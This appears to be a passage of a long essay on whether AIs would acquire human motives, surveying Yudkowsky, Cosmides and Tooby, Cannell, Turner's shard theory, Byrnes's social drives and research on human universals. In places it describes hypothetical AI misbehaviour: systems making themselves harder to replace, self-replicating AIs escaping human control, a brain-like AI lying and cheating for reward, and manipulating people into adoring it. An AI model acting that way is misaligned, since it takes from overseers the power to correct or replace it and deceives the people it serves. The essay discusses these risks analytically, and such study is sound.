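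Yudkowsky's chess tournament suggests a way to judge between the two sides. An instinct to protect themselves would not have helped the AIs in it, because they could survive only by winning at chess. A commercial AI survives as long as people keep using it, and it may be able to prolong that use by making itself harder to replace. If systems that do so last longer, selection will favour them whether or not anyone intended it. But if developers detect and remove the tendency every time, selection will favour systems that let people decide whether to replace them.

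Boudry accepts that his reassurance depends on people staying in charge of the breeding. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos proposed an imaginary factory in which millions of robots fight for control and the winners reproduce, and Boudry agrees that it would produce ruthless creatures. He thinks a likelier danger is that AIs will go feral, as domestic animals sometimes do, by copying and recombining themselves outside human control. He expects that after millions of rounds of this they would be as hard to get rid of as weeds, and he thinks self-replicating AIs should probably be banned.

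## Whether human motives are inherited or learned, 2002 onwards

Yudkowsky treats human motives as the product of complex inherited mechanisms. On this view, a desire for revenge needs a specific cause, and a machine without that cause will not have the desire. But people also learn a great deal, and if they learn most of what they want, a machine that can learn might come to want the same things without anyone intending it.

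### The theory of mind behind the argument

In his 2002 paper *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky applied to intelligence Tooby and Cosmides's framework, in which natural selection builds complex machinery one useful step at a time. He argued that intelligence comes from many interdependent parts that do different internal jobs. The heart, he pointed out, supplies the body with oxygen rather than running down prey, and an animal that loses it dies.

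The paper divides a mind into five levels, from bottom to top: computer code (or neurons in a human), the senses, concepts, thoughts, and deliberation, the reasoning that people experience as an inner voice. Emotions and instincts influence deliberation in ways that helped our ancestors. Deliberation is the newest level, so the older parts of the mind have had little time to adapt to it, and they often work against what people say they want. Yudkowsky suggested that if people could rewrite their own code, they would make themselves enjoy the treadmill and feel less bored when doing their taxes.

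He called evolution "a useful inspiration but a dangerous template". Evolution had to produce very complicated animals without general intelligence before it produced one with some. He expected engineers to work the other way round, starting with a crude but complete mind and improving it. He also worried that engineers would simplify too much. Evidence from brain damage suggested that the machinery humans use to recognise faces, which an AI might seem not to need, also helps them become expert at telling other things apart by sight.

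Yudkowsky accused AI researchers of "physics envy". Physicists look for simple laws beneath complicated events, and he thought AI researchers had spent most of the field's fifty years looking for something similar beneath intelligence. One project would try an idea, such as logic or networks of simple units working in parallel, and the next would discard it for another. He didn't believe that intelligence had a single essence. Researchers already knew that the bottom layer of an AI would be ones and zeroes, but he thought this was about as helpful as knowing that a bicycle is made of atoms.

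Yudkowsky used arithmetic to explain what he thought these projects left out. He imagined researchers who don't know how a computer adds and try to teach a machine arithmetic by storing every sum as a separate fact. For pairs of 32-bit numbers, there are 2³² × 2³² sums, or about 18 billion billion. A circuit that adds bit by bit doesn't need to store any of them. He suspected that AI programs similarly lacked common sense because their builders had stored conclusions without the machinery that reaches them. He admitted that the comparison didn't prove this.

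### Thousands of instincts

In *The Modular Nature of Human Intelligence*, Cosmides and Tooby argued that humans behave more flexibly than other animals because they have more instincts. The psychologist William James had put forward this view in 1890, and it contradicts the common belief that other animals run on instinct while humans have replaced instinct with reason. In their account, each instinct is a circuit for one kind of problem, such as choosing a mate or avoiding disease, so a species with more circuits can solve more kinds of problem. Cosmides and Tooby thought that humans had thousands of these circuits.

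They were arguing against social scientists who, they said, saw the mind as a blank slate with a few general learning abilities, so that everything people think and feel comes from outside. One of their replies was that a person who smells dung moves away, while a female dung fly heads towards it and lays her eggs there. The dung is the same in both cases, so the difference must be in the animals. This is a strong argument that an animal needs some inborn likes and dislikes, but it doesn't show that humans have thousands of specialised circuits.

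Some of the best-known evidence for such a circuit comes from a card puzzle, which Mitchell (1999) describes in *Can Evolution Explain How the Mind Works?* Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to pick the cards that must be turned over to check that every card with a D has a 3 on the back. The answer is D and 7, but most people choose D alone, or D and 3. In another version, the cards stand for customers in a bar and show beer, Coke, 25 and 16. The rule is that beer drinkers must be at least eighteen. Most people correctly check the beer drinker and the sixteen-year-old, although the logic is the same.

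Further experiments suggested that familiar objects weren't enough to produce this improvement, and Cosmides concluded that people have an evolved mechanism for catching cheats. A species that exchanges favours would need one, since otherwise those who took favours without returning them would do best. But adults have also had years of practice at enforcing rules and getting round them, so the puzzle is better evidence that the ability is specialised than that people are born with it. Mitchell thought the idea of independent special-purpose modules had some support in 1999 but was far from generally accepted among cognitive scientists.

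Yudkowsky also had doubts. A reader commenting on *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* asked whether Tooby and Cosmides were right about how much of human intelligence consists of specialised modules. He replied that they were closer to the truth than the social scientists they criticised, but had swung the pendulum "slightly too far". Humans can learn many more tasks that their ancestors never faced than chimpanzees can, and he argued that no number of circuits for ancestral tasks would explain this. He thought the more important divisions were between general components, such as memory and category formation. The 2002 paper, which he now described as an incomplete reply to Tooby and Cosmides, had already argued that nobody could match human reasoning by writing a separate program for each kind of problem.

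This disagreement was about abilities. Yudkowsky went on using their account of where motives come from.

Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021), in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, blamed the length of the dispute on the word "module". The philosopher Jerry Fodor used it for parts of the mind that work automatically, outside the control of a central self. Evolutionary psychologists meant only that different parts of the mind have different functions. Pietraszewski and Wertz argued that the two sides had misunderstood each other for decades, and recommended dropping the word. That may end one quarrel, but it doesn't settle where specialised functions come from, since reading is a specialised skill that nobody thinks humans evolved to have.

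### The brain as a general learner

Jacob Cannell, who blogs about AI and neuroscience, argued in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015) that genes supply the brain's learning machinery, a system of rewards, a rough layout and a small library of simple circuits, and that the brain learns the rest from experience. He estimated that culture accounts for 99.999% of an adult's mind, but gave no calculation to support the figure.

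His best evidence comes from brains that receive unusual signals. In 2000 researchers reported rerouting the nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. That part developed features typical of the visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, though not as well as usual. Some blind people have learned a primitive kind of sight from a device that turns images into sensations on the tongue. Others find their way by making clicks and listening to the echoes, which they process largely in areas that handle vision in sighted people.

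One of the first readers to object pointed out that the same brain areas do the same jobs in nearly everyone, and that damage to particular areas can leave people unable to recognise faces. Cannell replied that damage to an area destroys what the brain has learned there. That explains the initial loss, but not why another area so often fails to take over.

The experiments show that much of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, can learn jobs it didn't evolve for. But they tested perception in animals and people, not motivation. A ferret that sees with its auditory cortex presumably still gets hungry and avoids pain.

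Cannell's conclusion about machines was very different from Yudkowsky's. In his view, if brains and computers can use the same kind of learning, what they learn from matters most. He expected a general learner with a roughly human body, growing up in the real world, to develop something like a human mind. For safety, he proposed educating AIs in virtual worlds, starting with worlds that had no computers in them, and keeping the AIs from finding out that the worlds were simulated.

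Cannell's account still starts from inborn rewards. Babies have simple taste preferences, which experience gradually refines, and some people grow up to like coffee and beer. A machine would need its own starting point, and Cannell acknowledged that the problem of giving it the right values was still unsolved.

The essay also said that LessWrong's founding essays, most of which Yudkowsky wrote, drew heavily on Cosmides and Tooby. In a later discussion on the site, a commenter supported this by citing the 2002 paper's use of Cosmides and Tooby's framework and a later post by Yudkowsky that opens with a quotation from them. The commenter was apparently Cannell, since the comments use his terms and make his case. Another reader kept asking which claim in the founding essays was false because of this influence, and didn't get an answer he found specific enough.

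Yudkowsky's citations show that the influence is real, but that doesn't make the ideas he took from the works he cited wrong. One of the quotations in the comments was his remark about the pendulum, which suggests he was less committed to specialised circuits than the commenter claimed.

### Genes and the fear of death

In July 2022 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher then at the University of California, Berkeley, asked how genes could make anyone afraid of death. He compared the problem to building an AI that values trees. A trained AI may well have a concept of a tree, but nobody can predict where in its network the concept will be, so it is very hard to write a program before training that will find the concept and attach a reward to it.

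Turner argued that the same difficulty applies to genes. Children have to learn what death is, and the neurons that represent it probably differ from person to person, so genes can't specify a connection to those neurons. For the same reason, they can't directly reward thoughts about high status or punish thoughts about cheating on a partner. They can use the senses, because the nerves from the eye arrive in a predictable place, so a circuit that rewards the sight of a cute face would be possible.

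With Quintin Pope, Turner developed these ideas into shard theory, which says that human values are habits of decision that grow out of simple inborn rewards. In 2022 he put the chance that genes reach several important learned concepts at well under 10%, but by October 2024 he had raised it to 30%, because researchers had found a way to make a neural network store particular things in a chosen region. One reader had suggested another way genes might reach a learned concept, which was to contain the equivalent of a few crude pictures of trees and attach the reward to whichever neurons responded most strongly to them.

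Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objected in *The heritability of human values* (2022) that shard theory was a version of the blank slate. He thought Turner's argument rested on a misunderstanding of evolution. Genes vary, and the variants that happen to build a better organ spread, so genes never have to examine a finished organ and work out how to build it. If genes couldn't produce a fear because they can't find it in the adult brain, Miller argued, they couldn't produce a spine, a heart or a retina either.

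Turner asked how a baby with no idea of death develops into an adult who dreads a diagnosis. The comparison with organs doesn't address this, because a heart forms in much the same place in every embryo, and an embryo doesn't have to learn what a heart is. Turner agreed that selection favours animals that avoid dying. Jumping spiders, one of Miller's examples, have extra eyes that detect predators behind them, and they presumably manage this without a concept of death.

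Miller made a better point in the LessWrong discussion of his essay, and credited it to Cosmides and Tooby. Genes can rely on anything present in the environment in every generation. For example, they don't have to specify everything about how objects move, because every child will see objects move. Similarly, a motive could develop in nearly everyone from both genes and ordinary childhood experience. If so, engineers who copied only the genetic part into a machine would not get the motive.

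### Values that run in families

Most of Miller's essay was about heritability. He cited a 2015 review of twin studies that covered 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins. On average, genetic differences accounted for 49% of the variation between people, while growing up in the same family usually had a negligible effect. Even abstract political and religious values are moderately heritable. Miller added that the heritability of behaviour tends to rise as people grow up. He thought shard theory implied the opposite, because in that theory genes set up a reward system early on and experience shapes the rest.

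Tooby and Cosmides had pointed out in 1990 that such figures reveal little about the machinery everyone shares. A heritable value also does not need machinery of its own. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in the LessWrong discussion that people may inherit different reward systems and learn different values as a result.

In his example, Alice has inborn rewards that would make authoritarian ideas appealing to her, but she never hears any during her sheltered childhood. By adulthood she has met more people and read more, and has probably come across arguments for authoritarianism that she likes. Her genes influence her politics more at forty than at ten because she has had more ideas to choose from. Heritability that rises with age is therefore compatible with a brain that learns its values.

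Pope was surprised that Miller took shard theory for a blank slate theory. He roughly guessed that genes explain about half the variation in a given trait, and he said the theory was mostly about how genes influence values. Miller's figures are strong evidence against the idea that upbringing alone determines what people want, but neither Pope nor Byrnes held that view.

### Learning and steering

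*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) is the latest version of Byrnes's theory, which combines a general learner with inborn drives. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, and a steering subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem. The learning subsystem starts more or less at random and builds up a person's whole understanding of the world, while genes specify how the steering subsystem works. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* compares the learning subsystem to an untrained neural network and says that the steering subsystem sets the goals and rewards that shape what it learns.

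Byrnes told Miller that describing the inborn rewards might take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult likes might take millions or billions. Byrnes likes the Charles River, for example, but doesn't think he has a gene for it. His genes may affect his sense of beauty, and he would probably like the river a bit more if his first kiss had been there.

The size of the genome makes some division like this hard to avoid. The genome has about 3 billion letters, each with four possible values, so it holds at most 6 billion bits. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. Even at one bit per connection, a complete list would need about 17,000 times the genome's capacity. Genes can still produce a lot of structure by repeating a pattern, as another participant in the Miller discussion pointed out. 6 billion bits is also 750 megabytes, which is plenty of room for an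 elaborate fear or appetite, even though the genes must also build the rest of the body. The calculation suggests that people learn most of what they know, but it doesn't imply that they inherit only a few simple motives.

Byrnes still has to explain how an inborn circuit could respond to something as abstract as an insult. He starts with signals that genes can equip the brain to detect. The superior colliculus, in the brainstem, picks out simple visual patterns such as faces. The amygdala can learn which activity in the cortex goes with those signals, so that eventually the thought of a person sets off a reaction that at first required a face. Genes don't have to specify where the brain will store the idea of a person, because learning determines that in each brain. Cannell has suggested something similar, based on imprinting, the process by which ducklings learn to follow their mother.

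Byrnes assembled his hypothesis from other people's findings and calls it a sketch. If something like it is correct, Turner's problem has a solution.

In 2025 Byrnes worked out what the social part of the steering subsystem might reward. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) describes four rewards, which differ in whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about you.

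| What the other person is doing | If a friend | If an enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling pleasure or pain | Sympathy: you want them to be happy | Schadenfreude: you want them to suffer |
| Thinking about you | Approval: you want them to like and admire you | Provocation: you want to pick a fight |

Byrnes thinks that pride, norm-following and the pursuit of status all develop from the reward for approval. If he is right, the inherited part of a desire for revenge could be much simpler than Yudkowsky supposed in 2001, and people could learn most of the detail. That weakens the argument that such a desire is too complicated to appear in a machine by accident. But a programmer is still unlikely to reward a machine for other people's suffering without noticing.

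Byrnes reaches much the same conclusion about machines as Yudkowsky. He expects that, without further work on its motives, an AI that learned the way a brain does would be a "ruthless sociopath" that lied and cheated to get its reward. His research is about how to give such an AI better motives. He would start with sympathy and approval and leave out the two hostile rewards.

Copying human motives exactly might not work, because a machine would not grow up in a human body or culture. Sympathy alone might lead it to strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. A machine that wanted approval might brainwash people into adoring it. A machine might also sympathise with the wrong things and neglect people to look after teddy bears. Byrnes has possible answers to some of these problems but considers the whole matter unsolved.

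### The iron law of intelligence

The 2015 essay in which Tooby dismissed fears of AI as primate dramas was mostly about intelligence. He proposed an "iron law", according to which a program that makes you intelligent about one thing makes you stupid about others. He concluded that there could be no master algorithm for general intelligence, and that general intelligence would not simply appear once computers had enough transistors. Nature had combined many specialised programs, which he called idiot savants, with ways of deciding which to rely on. The programs can still conflict, as his fear of falling and his need to get to safety once did when he was halfway up a cliff in the Sierra.

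The iron law has been a poor forecast about AI. Developers of the leading models in 2026 train a single network on a very wide range of material, then train it further on particular kinds of task. The model can then write software, prove theorems, translate and answer medical questions. Much of the progress has come from adding data and computing power, the approach that Tooby thought would fail.

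A weaker version of the law is true. No method can do well on every conceivable problem, because an assumption that helps in one possible world will mislead in another. But an AI only has to deal with the actual world, where the same regularities turn up in many subjects. A trained network may also develop specialised parts without being designed to. If so, Tooby was right that intelligence needs specialised parts, but wrong that engineers would have to build each one.

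Later progress in neural networks has also challenged Yudkowsky's complaint about physics envy. In 2002 he wrote that engineers could train neural networks on any problem easy enough for the available computing power, but he didn't think this made the networks generally intelligent. Computing power then increased enormously. The basic rule for adjusting a network fits on a page, and with enough data it has produced much of the complexity that he expected designers to supply. Cannell considers the success of larger models the greatest confirmation of his 2015 essay.

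### Abilities and motives

The success of general learning shows that an ability can be very complicated without any person or gene specifying it in detail, and the same could be true of a motive. In 2001 Yudkowsky allowed that an intricate human drive could get into a machine if a programmer put it there or if something like the original natural selection produced it. His premise that complex machinery needs a cause is still sound, but training is another possible cause.

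It doesn't follow that humans learn their motives. In 2015, a critic of Cannell complained that people kept announcing that the latest AI technique was how the brain worked. The critic also noted that neural networks needed far more examples than a person does, which suggested that people start with more built in. Language models still read vastly more words than any child hears.

Learning about a motive is also different from having it. A model, like a detective, can predict what a jealous husband will do without being jealous. A program rewarded for points in a video game learns to get points, and a different reward would teach it to do something else. This is why Cosmides and Tooby's argument about the dung fly still holds. However good an animal is at learning, something has to make dung attractive or repulsive to it in the first place.

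The three accounts of human motives differ in what they imply for a machine.

| Account | What humans inherit | What a machine would need to have a similar motive |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmides and Tooby | Thousands of specialised circuits | A copy of the circuit, or a history of selection like ours |
| Byrnes | A general learner and a set of social rewards | Similar rewards and similar experience |
| Cannell | A general learner and simple rewards | Mostly similar experience |

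If either of the first two accounts is right, human social motives will not appear in a machine just because it is good at learning. Only Cannell's account could make them likely by default, and it depends on the machine having experiences like ours. No company has raised an AI in a human body, but many have trained AIs on human writing. Byrnes argued in July 2026 that language models still owe most of their power to imitation rather than rewards, which means they might acquire something like human motives without any of the social drives he describes.

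## How alike human minds are, 2006 onwards

Yudkowsky's explanation of anthropomorphism requires people to have much the same motives, whether inherited or learned. You can predict a stranger by imagining yourself in their place only if your minds work in roughly the same way. In 2001 he relied mostly on genetics to argue that human minds are this similar. Between 2006 and 2008 he restated the claim for readers interested in AI and added evidence from anthropology and psychology.

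### Bug-eyed monsters

Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that people forget something exists when it is universal enough. The claim appeared in a draft chapter on the risks of AI, later published in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Anthropologists, for example, don't report that the members of a newly discovered tribe breathe air and tell each other stories. He argued that people notice how they differ from one another, and that when they imagine another kind of mind, they fill in the parts humans share without realising it.

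Yudkowsky's example was the covers of old science fiction magazines, on which a giant insect carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist probably never reasoned that insects find women attractive. The woman looked attractive to him, and he took this for a fact about her instead of his own mind. In the draft, someone points this out, and the artist replies that the aliens will surely notice how much softer skin is than shell, and re-engineer themselves to like it. But an alien that likes shells has no reason to want to stop. Yudkowsky's point was that the original mistake can return at many steps in a long argument.

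He also cited a 1996 experiment by the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil. Their subjects firmly believed that God could be in several places and attend to several things at once. Yet when they retold stories in which God saved people from drowning, they described God as being in one place and doing one thing after another. A second group read the same stories about "Uncomp", a computer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the earth, and made the same mistake somewhat less often. Part of the effect may arise because stories have to relate events in some order. The experiment also concerned bodies and attention, so it doesn't show that people attribute human motives, such as resentment, to computers.

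### What is supposed to be universal

*The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, from June 2008, states the claim most fully. According to the post, everyone has a prefrontal cortex, a cerebellum and an amygdala, and plans using abstractions. People in every known culture seem to feel joy, sadness, fear, disgust, anger and surprise, and they show them with the same facial expressions. Einstein's brain must have had very nearly the same design as a village idiot's. Single mutations can break a mechanism in one person or tune it slightly in another, but nobody has a complicated mental organ that most people lack.

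The one exception Yudkowsky allowed was that men and women may have different emotional make-ups where selection pushed the sexes in opposite directions. If a trait helps one sex and does the other no harm, both will tend to get it, which is why men have nipples. The exception allows for differences without implying that there are many. In 2005 the psychologist Janet Hyde reviewed 46 meta-analyses of psychological sex differences and found that 78% of the differences were small or close to zero. Physical aggression and attitudes to casual sex were among the larger ones, and an evolutionary psychologist would expect opposed pressures in both areas.

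One reader complained that the doctrine was empty. Everyone may have a mechanism for pity, but some people feel a great deal of it and psychopaths hardly any, so knowing that pity is universal doesn't tell you how much to expect from a particular person. This complaint is right about predicting people. The doctrine is more informative about machines, because it suggests that humans differ in how strongly a shared mechanism operates, while a machine may lack the mechanism entirely.

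### Donald Brown's list

As evidence, Yudkowsky cited a list of human universals by Donald Brown, an anthropologist at Santa Barbara. Brown was sceptical at first. In *Human Universals (1991)*, Brown (2017) recalled losing a bet against a colleague, Donald Symons, who maintained that some sex differences in sexual behaviour were universal. Meanwhile, several famous exceptions to supposed universals were being disproved, including the claim that the Hopi of Arizona had no sense of time, which a linguist refuted in 1983. Brown presented his findings as a description of an imaginary tribe, the "Universal People".

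Brown (2002) supplied a version of *Human Universals* for a book by Pinker. It lists envy, pride, sexual jealousy, revenge, fear of death and a preference for one's own children and close kin. It also lists spears, levers, weather magic and anthropomorphization.

According to the headnote in *Donald E. Brown's List of Human Universals*, the list consists mainly of "surface" features of behaviour and language that ethnographers noted, and leaves out deeper mental structures that only theory or experiment would reveal. Yudkowsky got this nearly backwards when he described the list as psychological properties so common that anthropologists don't report them.

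Nobody can examine every society, so any claim of universality rests on a sample. Brown (2004), in *Human universals, human nature & human culture*, conceded that in most cases the sampling "has not been rigorous". Different observers wrote the original reports, sometimes decades apart. Brown's list even includes the Oedipus complex, Freud's theory that boys desire their mothers and resent their fathers, though Brown later said he would reconsider it.

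A more important problem is that a trait can be universal without being inborn. Brown gave three causes of universals. Some, such as cooking, are probably ancient inventions that people took with them wherever they went. Others reflect physical facts. For example, in a surprising number of unrelated languages the word for the pupil means a little person, apparently because people everywhere see tiny reflections of themselves in one another's eyes. A third group comes from the human mind itself, and only this group bears directly on Yudkowsky's claim.

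Dance shows how hard it can be to assign a trait to one of these groups. It is on the list, and many researchers have thought it an adaptation, but a 2025 study of the Northern Aché, a people of Paraguay, found neither dancing nor lullabies. The study drew on 122 months of fieldwork beginning in 1977, according to Andrew Fell, who publicised it for UC Davis. The Aché had lost other traditions too, including puberty ceremonies and hunting magic. The researchers compare dancing to making fire, which people have to invent and learn, rather than to smiling (ASU News, *New research suggests lullabies and dancing are not universal*, 2025).

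One of them, Manvir Singh, added that people might still have evolved adaptations for dancing. That seems fair. The Aché may be able to dance, in which case their example counts against dance as a universal behaviour but not against a shared mental capacity for it. Careful study of one small society can also remove other entries from the list, though nobody has yet found a people without anger or jealousy.

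### Faces

Yudkowsky put most weight on facial expressions. He thought them somewhat arbitrary, so it would be "startling confirmation" of the biology if every isolated tribe still smiled when happy. The draft of his chapter said that people everywhere indicate the six emotions "using the same facial expressions". The published version made the weaker claim that people everywhere use facial expressions to show them. The 2008 post returned to the stronger claim. LessWrong's *Human universal* repeats it and adds "Citation needed to Paul Ekman".

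Ekman and his colleague Wallace Friesen published the best-known study in 1971. They worked with 189 adults and 130 children among the Fore of New Guinea, choosing people who had seen no films and had little contact with outsiders. An interpreter told each person a one-line story, such as one about a man whose child has died and who feels sad, and the person picked the matching photograph. Adults chose from three photographs and children from two. Most people picked the expected face, though the adults could not reliably tell fear from surprise.

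Ekman also filmed Fore villagers acting out the stories and asked 34 American students to name the emotion from a choice of six.

| Emotion the villager was posing | Students who named it correctly |
|---|---|
| Happiness | 73% |
| Sadness | 68% |
| Anger | 51% |
| Disgust | 46% |
| Surprise | 27% |
| Fear | 18% |
| *Guessing at random* | *17%* |

The students recognised four of the emotions well above chance, surprise a little above it, and fear hardly at all. This is decent evidence that something is shared, but it gives little support to the claim that six expressions mean the same thing to everybody. The multiple-choice format also inflates the scores, because people can get an answer by eliminating the others.

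Maria Gendron and colleagues pointed out in a 2018 review that the strongest support for universality comes from a few reports on small-scale societies in the Pacific, published between 1969 and 1975. No further studies of such societies came out until after 2008, and some of those were less favourable. In 2016 Carlos Crivelli and colleagues found that adolescents in the Trobriand Islands usually saw a threat in the wide-eyed, gasping face that Westerners call fear.

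In 2019 Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues from different sides of the dispute published a review of more than 1,000 studies, asking how well people can read an emotion from a face. In these studies, mostly of adults in cities, angry people scowled only about 30% of the time, though that is more than chance. People also scowl when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache.

This finding seriously weakens the claim about expressions but does much less to weaken the claim about emotions, since people could all have the same capacity for anger and show it in many ways. Barrett goes further, arguing that the brain uses learned concepts to construct anger and fear from more general ingredients. Emotion Researcher's *Semantic Spaces, Big Data, and AI in Emotion Science* describes a related possibility, that people of different cultures recognise something simpler in a face, such as whether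 an event was abrupt or helped the person's goals. On such a view people still share complicated machinery, but Yudkowsky's six emotions would be the wrong list of its parts.

In 2021, Alan Cowen and colleagues studied a much larger sample, six million videos from 144 countries. They trained a neural network to label 16 kinds of facial expression, and a second network labelled what was going on in each video. People looked awestruck at fireworks, pained when lifting weights and triumphant at sporting events, and about 70% of the pattern linking expressions to situations held across 12 regions of the world. But the people who labelled the faces for training were English speakers in India, so the network's labels reflect one group's idea of what awe looks like. People who upload videos have also mostly seen many other people's videos, so a study like this cannot replace research on isolated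 groups like the Fore.

Cowen's group answered part of the criticism in 2024 by asking people what they felt. They analysed 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 short videos, mostly from North America, Europe and Japan. Facial movements predicted at least 12 dimensions of the feelings people reported, and similar movements went with similar feelings in all three regions, although many were stronger or weaker in Japan. Individuals also differed greatly in what the same video made them feel.

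Some of the best evidence that facial expressions are inborn comes from people blind from birth. David Matsumoto and Bob Willingham compared sighted judo athletes at the 2004 Olympics with blind ones at the Paralympics, including some blind from birth, and found that they made much the same faces when they won or lost. Other experiments suggest that expressions are less arbitrary than Yudkowsky thought. Widening the eyes in fear, for example, enlarges the field of vision. This makes it somewhat less surprising that people share the same expressions, though it also suggests another way selection could have favored them.

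### Personalities kept in balance

Readers of the 2008 post raised a different objection. One suggested that human personalities might come in several types, each doing well while it is rare, so that none takes over. He mentioned DRD4, a gene for a dopamine receptor in the brain, which some studies had linked to novelty-seeking. Another reader, Tyler, brought up a species of fig wasp that has both winged males that look like females and wingless males with jaws for slicing up their rivals. A third reader replied that every wasp might carry the instructions for both forms, much as men carry the genes for a uterus.

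If humans had types like these, we would expect people to fall into clusters and geneticists to find a few places in the genome with large effects. Researchers have found neither. Personality test scores mostly spread out smoothly, with the majority in the middle, and the early findings about DRD4 and similar genes have largely failed to replicate.

Personality is heritable. A 2015 meta-analysis by Tena Vukasović and Denis Bratko, covering more than 100,000 people, attributed about 40% of the variation in personality to genetic differences. But the genetic influence is spread over a very large number of places in the genome. In 2025 Ted Schwaba and colleagues compared the genomes of between 611,000 and 1.14 million people for each of the five traits that psychologists most often measure: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. They found 1,257 variants associated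 with the traits. All common variants together accounted for 4.8% to 9.3% of the variation in each trait.

If people differ in the settings of shared machinery, one would expect thousands of tiny genetic influences, since recombination would scatter the parts of any separate design. Selection may still favour bold people in some conditions and cautious people in others, which would preserve both kinds of variant. The reader may therefore have been right that selection maintains a balance, but wrong that people fall into distinct types.

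### Students and foragers

Much of what psychologists call human nature describes Western students. In 2010 Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan drew attention to a survey of leading psychology journals, in which 96% of the subjects came from countries with 12% of the world's population. They argued that these people are often unusual, even in how they see. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other has arrowheads pointing inwards. The illusion strongly affects American students, but a study from the 1960s found that it hardly affected San foragers in the Kalahari.

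That example is now less secure. Dorsa Amir and Chaz Firestone argued in 2025 that the illusion probably doesn't depend on culture, since various animals experience it, as do people born blind who have just gained their sight. Other examples have held up better. When Michael Gurven and colleagues gave a personality questionnaire to 632 adults of the Tsimane, who forage and farm in the Bolivian Amazon, they did not find the usual five traits. The Tsimane varied mainly along two broad dimensions, roughly how sociable and helpful they were and how hard they worked.

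Kroupin, Davis and Henrich (2025), in *Beyond Newton*, complain that cognitive science still takes universality for granted after half a century of criticism. One of their counterexamples, literacy, is more serious than it looks, because reading is a skill with many interdependent parts and a stretch of the visual cortex specialises in it. People who never learned to read don't have this machinery, so two healthy adults can differ in complex mental machinery if the machinery comes from culture.

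The genetic argument could never rule this out, because it concerns only what people inherit. If culture can build something as complex as reading, it might also build complex motives, and people would then have less in common in what they want than the post implies.

### The last ten thousand years

In 2010 Kaj Sotala, a regular writer on LessWrong, disputed the site's prevailing belief. His post, *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind*, mostly summarises *The 10,000 Year Explosion*, a book by Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending, who argued that human evolution has sped up since farming began. They accepted that 50,000 years is probably too short for new complex adaptations, but said that small changes spread quickly and can have powerful effects.

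Dogs are their best example. Wolves became dogs only about 15,000 years ago, and most modern breeds are at most a couple of centuries old. A Border collie learns a new command after about five repetitions, whereas a basset hound needs 80 to 100 and then obeys only a quarter of the time. A Russian scientist bred tame foxes in forty years. Breeders select much harder than nature usually does, so nobody should expect human groups to differ as dog breeds do. As far as anyone knows, a tame fox has no mental organ that a wild one lacks, but the difference in their behaviour matters a good deal to anyone handling them.

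The book also disputed a common inference from the figure Tooby and Cosmides had cited, that 85% of human genetic variation lies within groups. In dogs the figure is about 70%, yet a Great Dane is reliably bigger than a Chihuahua, because many small genetic differences add up in the same direction. The logic is sound, but it doesn't establish that human groups differ in any particular mental trait, and the book's hypotheses about differences in intelligence remain speculative and widely disputed. Even if one of them were true, the groups would differ only in the settings of a mental design they still shared.

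Geneticists can now use ancient DNA to follow selection through time instead of inferring it from living people. In 2024 Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues compared 8,433 people who had lived in Europe and western Asia over the past 14,000 years with 6,510 living ones. They identified 347 places in the genome where selection had very probably changed the frequency of a variant, so Cochran and Harpending were right that selection had been active. The main genetic risk factor for coeliac disease rose from about 0% to 20% in 4,000 years, and blood type B rose from 0% to 8% in 6,000.

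Some of the changes may involve the mind. Combinations of variants associated today with a lower risk of schizophrenia and with more years of schooling became more common. Because nobody went to school in the Bronze Age, it is unclear what selection was acting on, as the researchers acknowledged. They also tracked only changes in how common existing variants were, and many of these variants have very small effects. A population can lose a complex adaptation much faster than it can gain one. Cave fish, for example, lose their sight within a few thousand years. But nothing in these results suggests that any human group has lost an emotion.

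### The tiny dot

Yudkowsky thought all this human variety occupied a very small part of what is possible. In his chapter, he asked the reader to imagine a map of mind design space, the set of all possible minds. A tiny circle contains all humans, a slightly larger one contains all biological life, and the rest of the map contains all other possible minds. Two AIs, he wrote, might be less similar to each other than you are to a petunia. You and the petunia share ATP synthase, a molecular machine that has barely changed in two billion years, while two AI programs need not share an ancestor.

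A difference that looks large to people can be small within the space of possible minds. A miser and a philanthropist seem like opposites, but both understand money, care what others think of them, get bored, and would be upset to lose a child. We don't mention these traits when comparing the two because they don't vary between people. A machine could differ from both of them in all of these ways. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* describes the usual mistake as treating AIs like a weird tribe from across the river and asking what peculiar customs they have.

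In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, also from June 2008, Yudkowsky put an upper limit on the number of possible minds whose design fits into a trillion bits. The limit is 2 to the power of a trillion, a number about 300 billion digits long. Each of these minds is a chance for a claim that all minds do something to be false, and for a claim that at least one mind does it to be true.

The arithmetic proves less than it seems to. Most strings of a trillion bits aren't minds, just as most strings of letters aren't novels, and many of the strings that are minds would differ only trivially. A claim also isn't false just because it has many chances to be false. The sum of two odd numbers is always even, however many pairs you try. Omohundro's argument that most goals give a machine a reason to keep running covers a very large part of the space of possible minds, and Yudkowsky accepted something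 close to it. The size of the space does rule out assuming that a mind has some feature merely because it is a mind.

Saying how far apart two minds are is even harder, because the answer depends on what you compare. Suppose Ann would play the same move as a machine in 90 of 100 chess positions, and the same move as Ben in 50. On 100 questions about what to do with a crying child, she agrees with Ben on 90 and with the machine on 10. If both tests count equally, Ben is closer to Ann, with 140 agreements to the machine's 100. If chess counts three times as much, the machine is closer, by 280 to 240, and nothing in the minds themselves determines which weighting to use.

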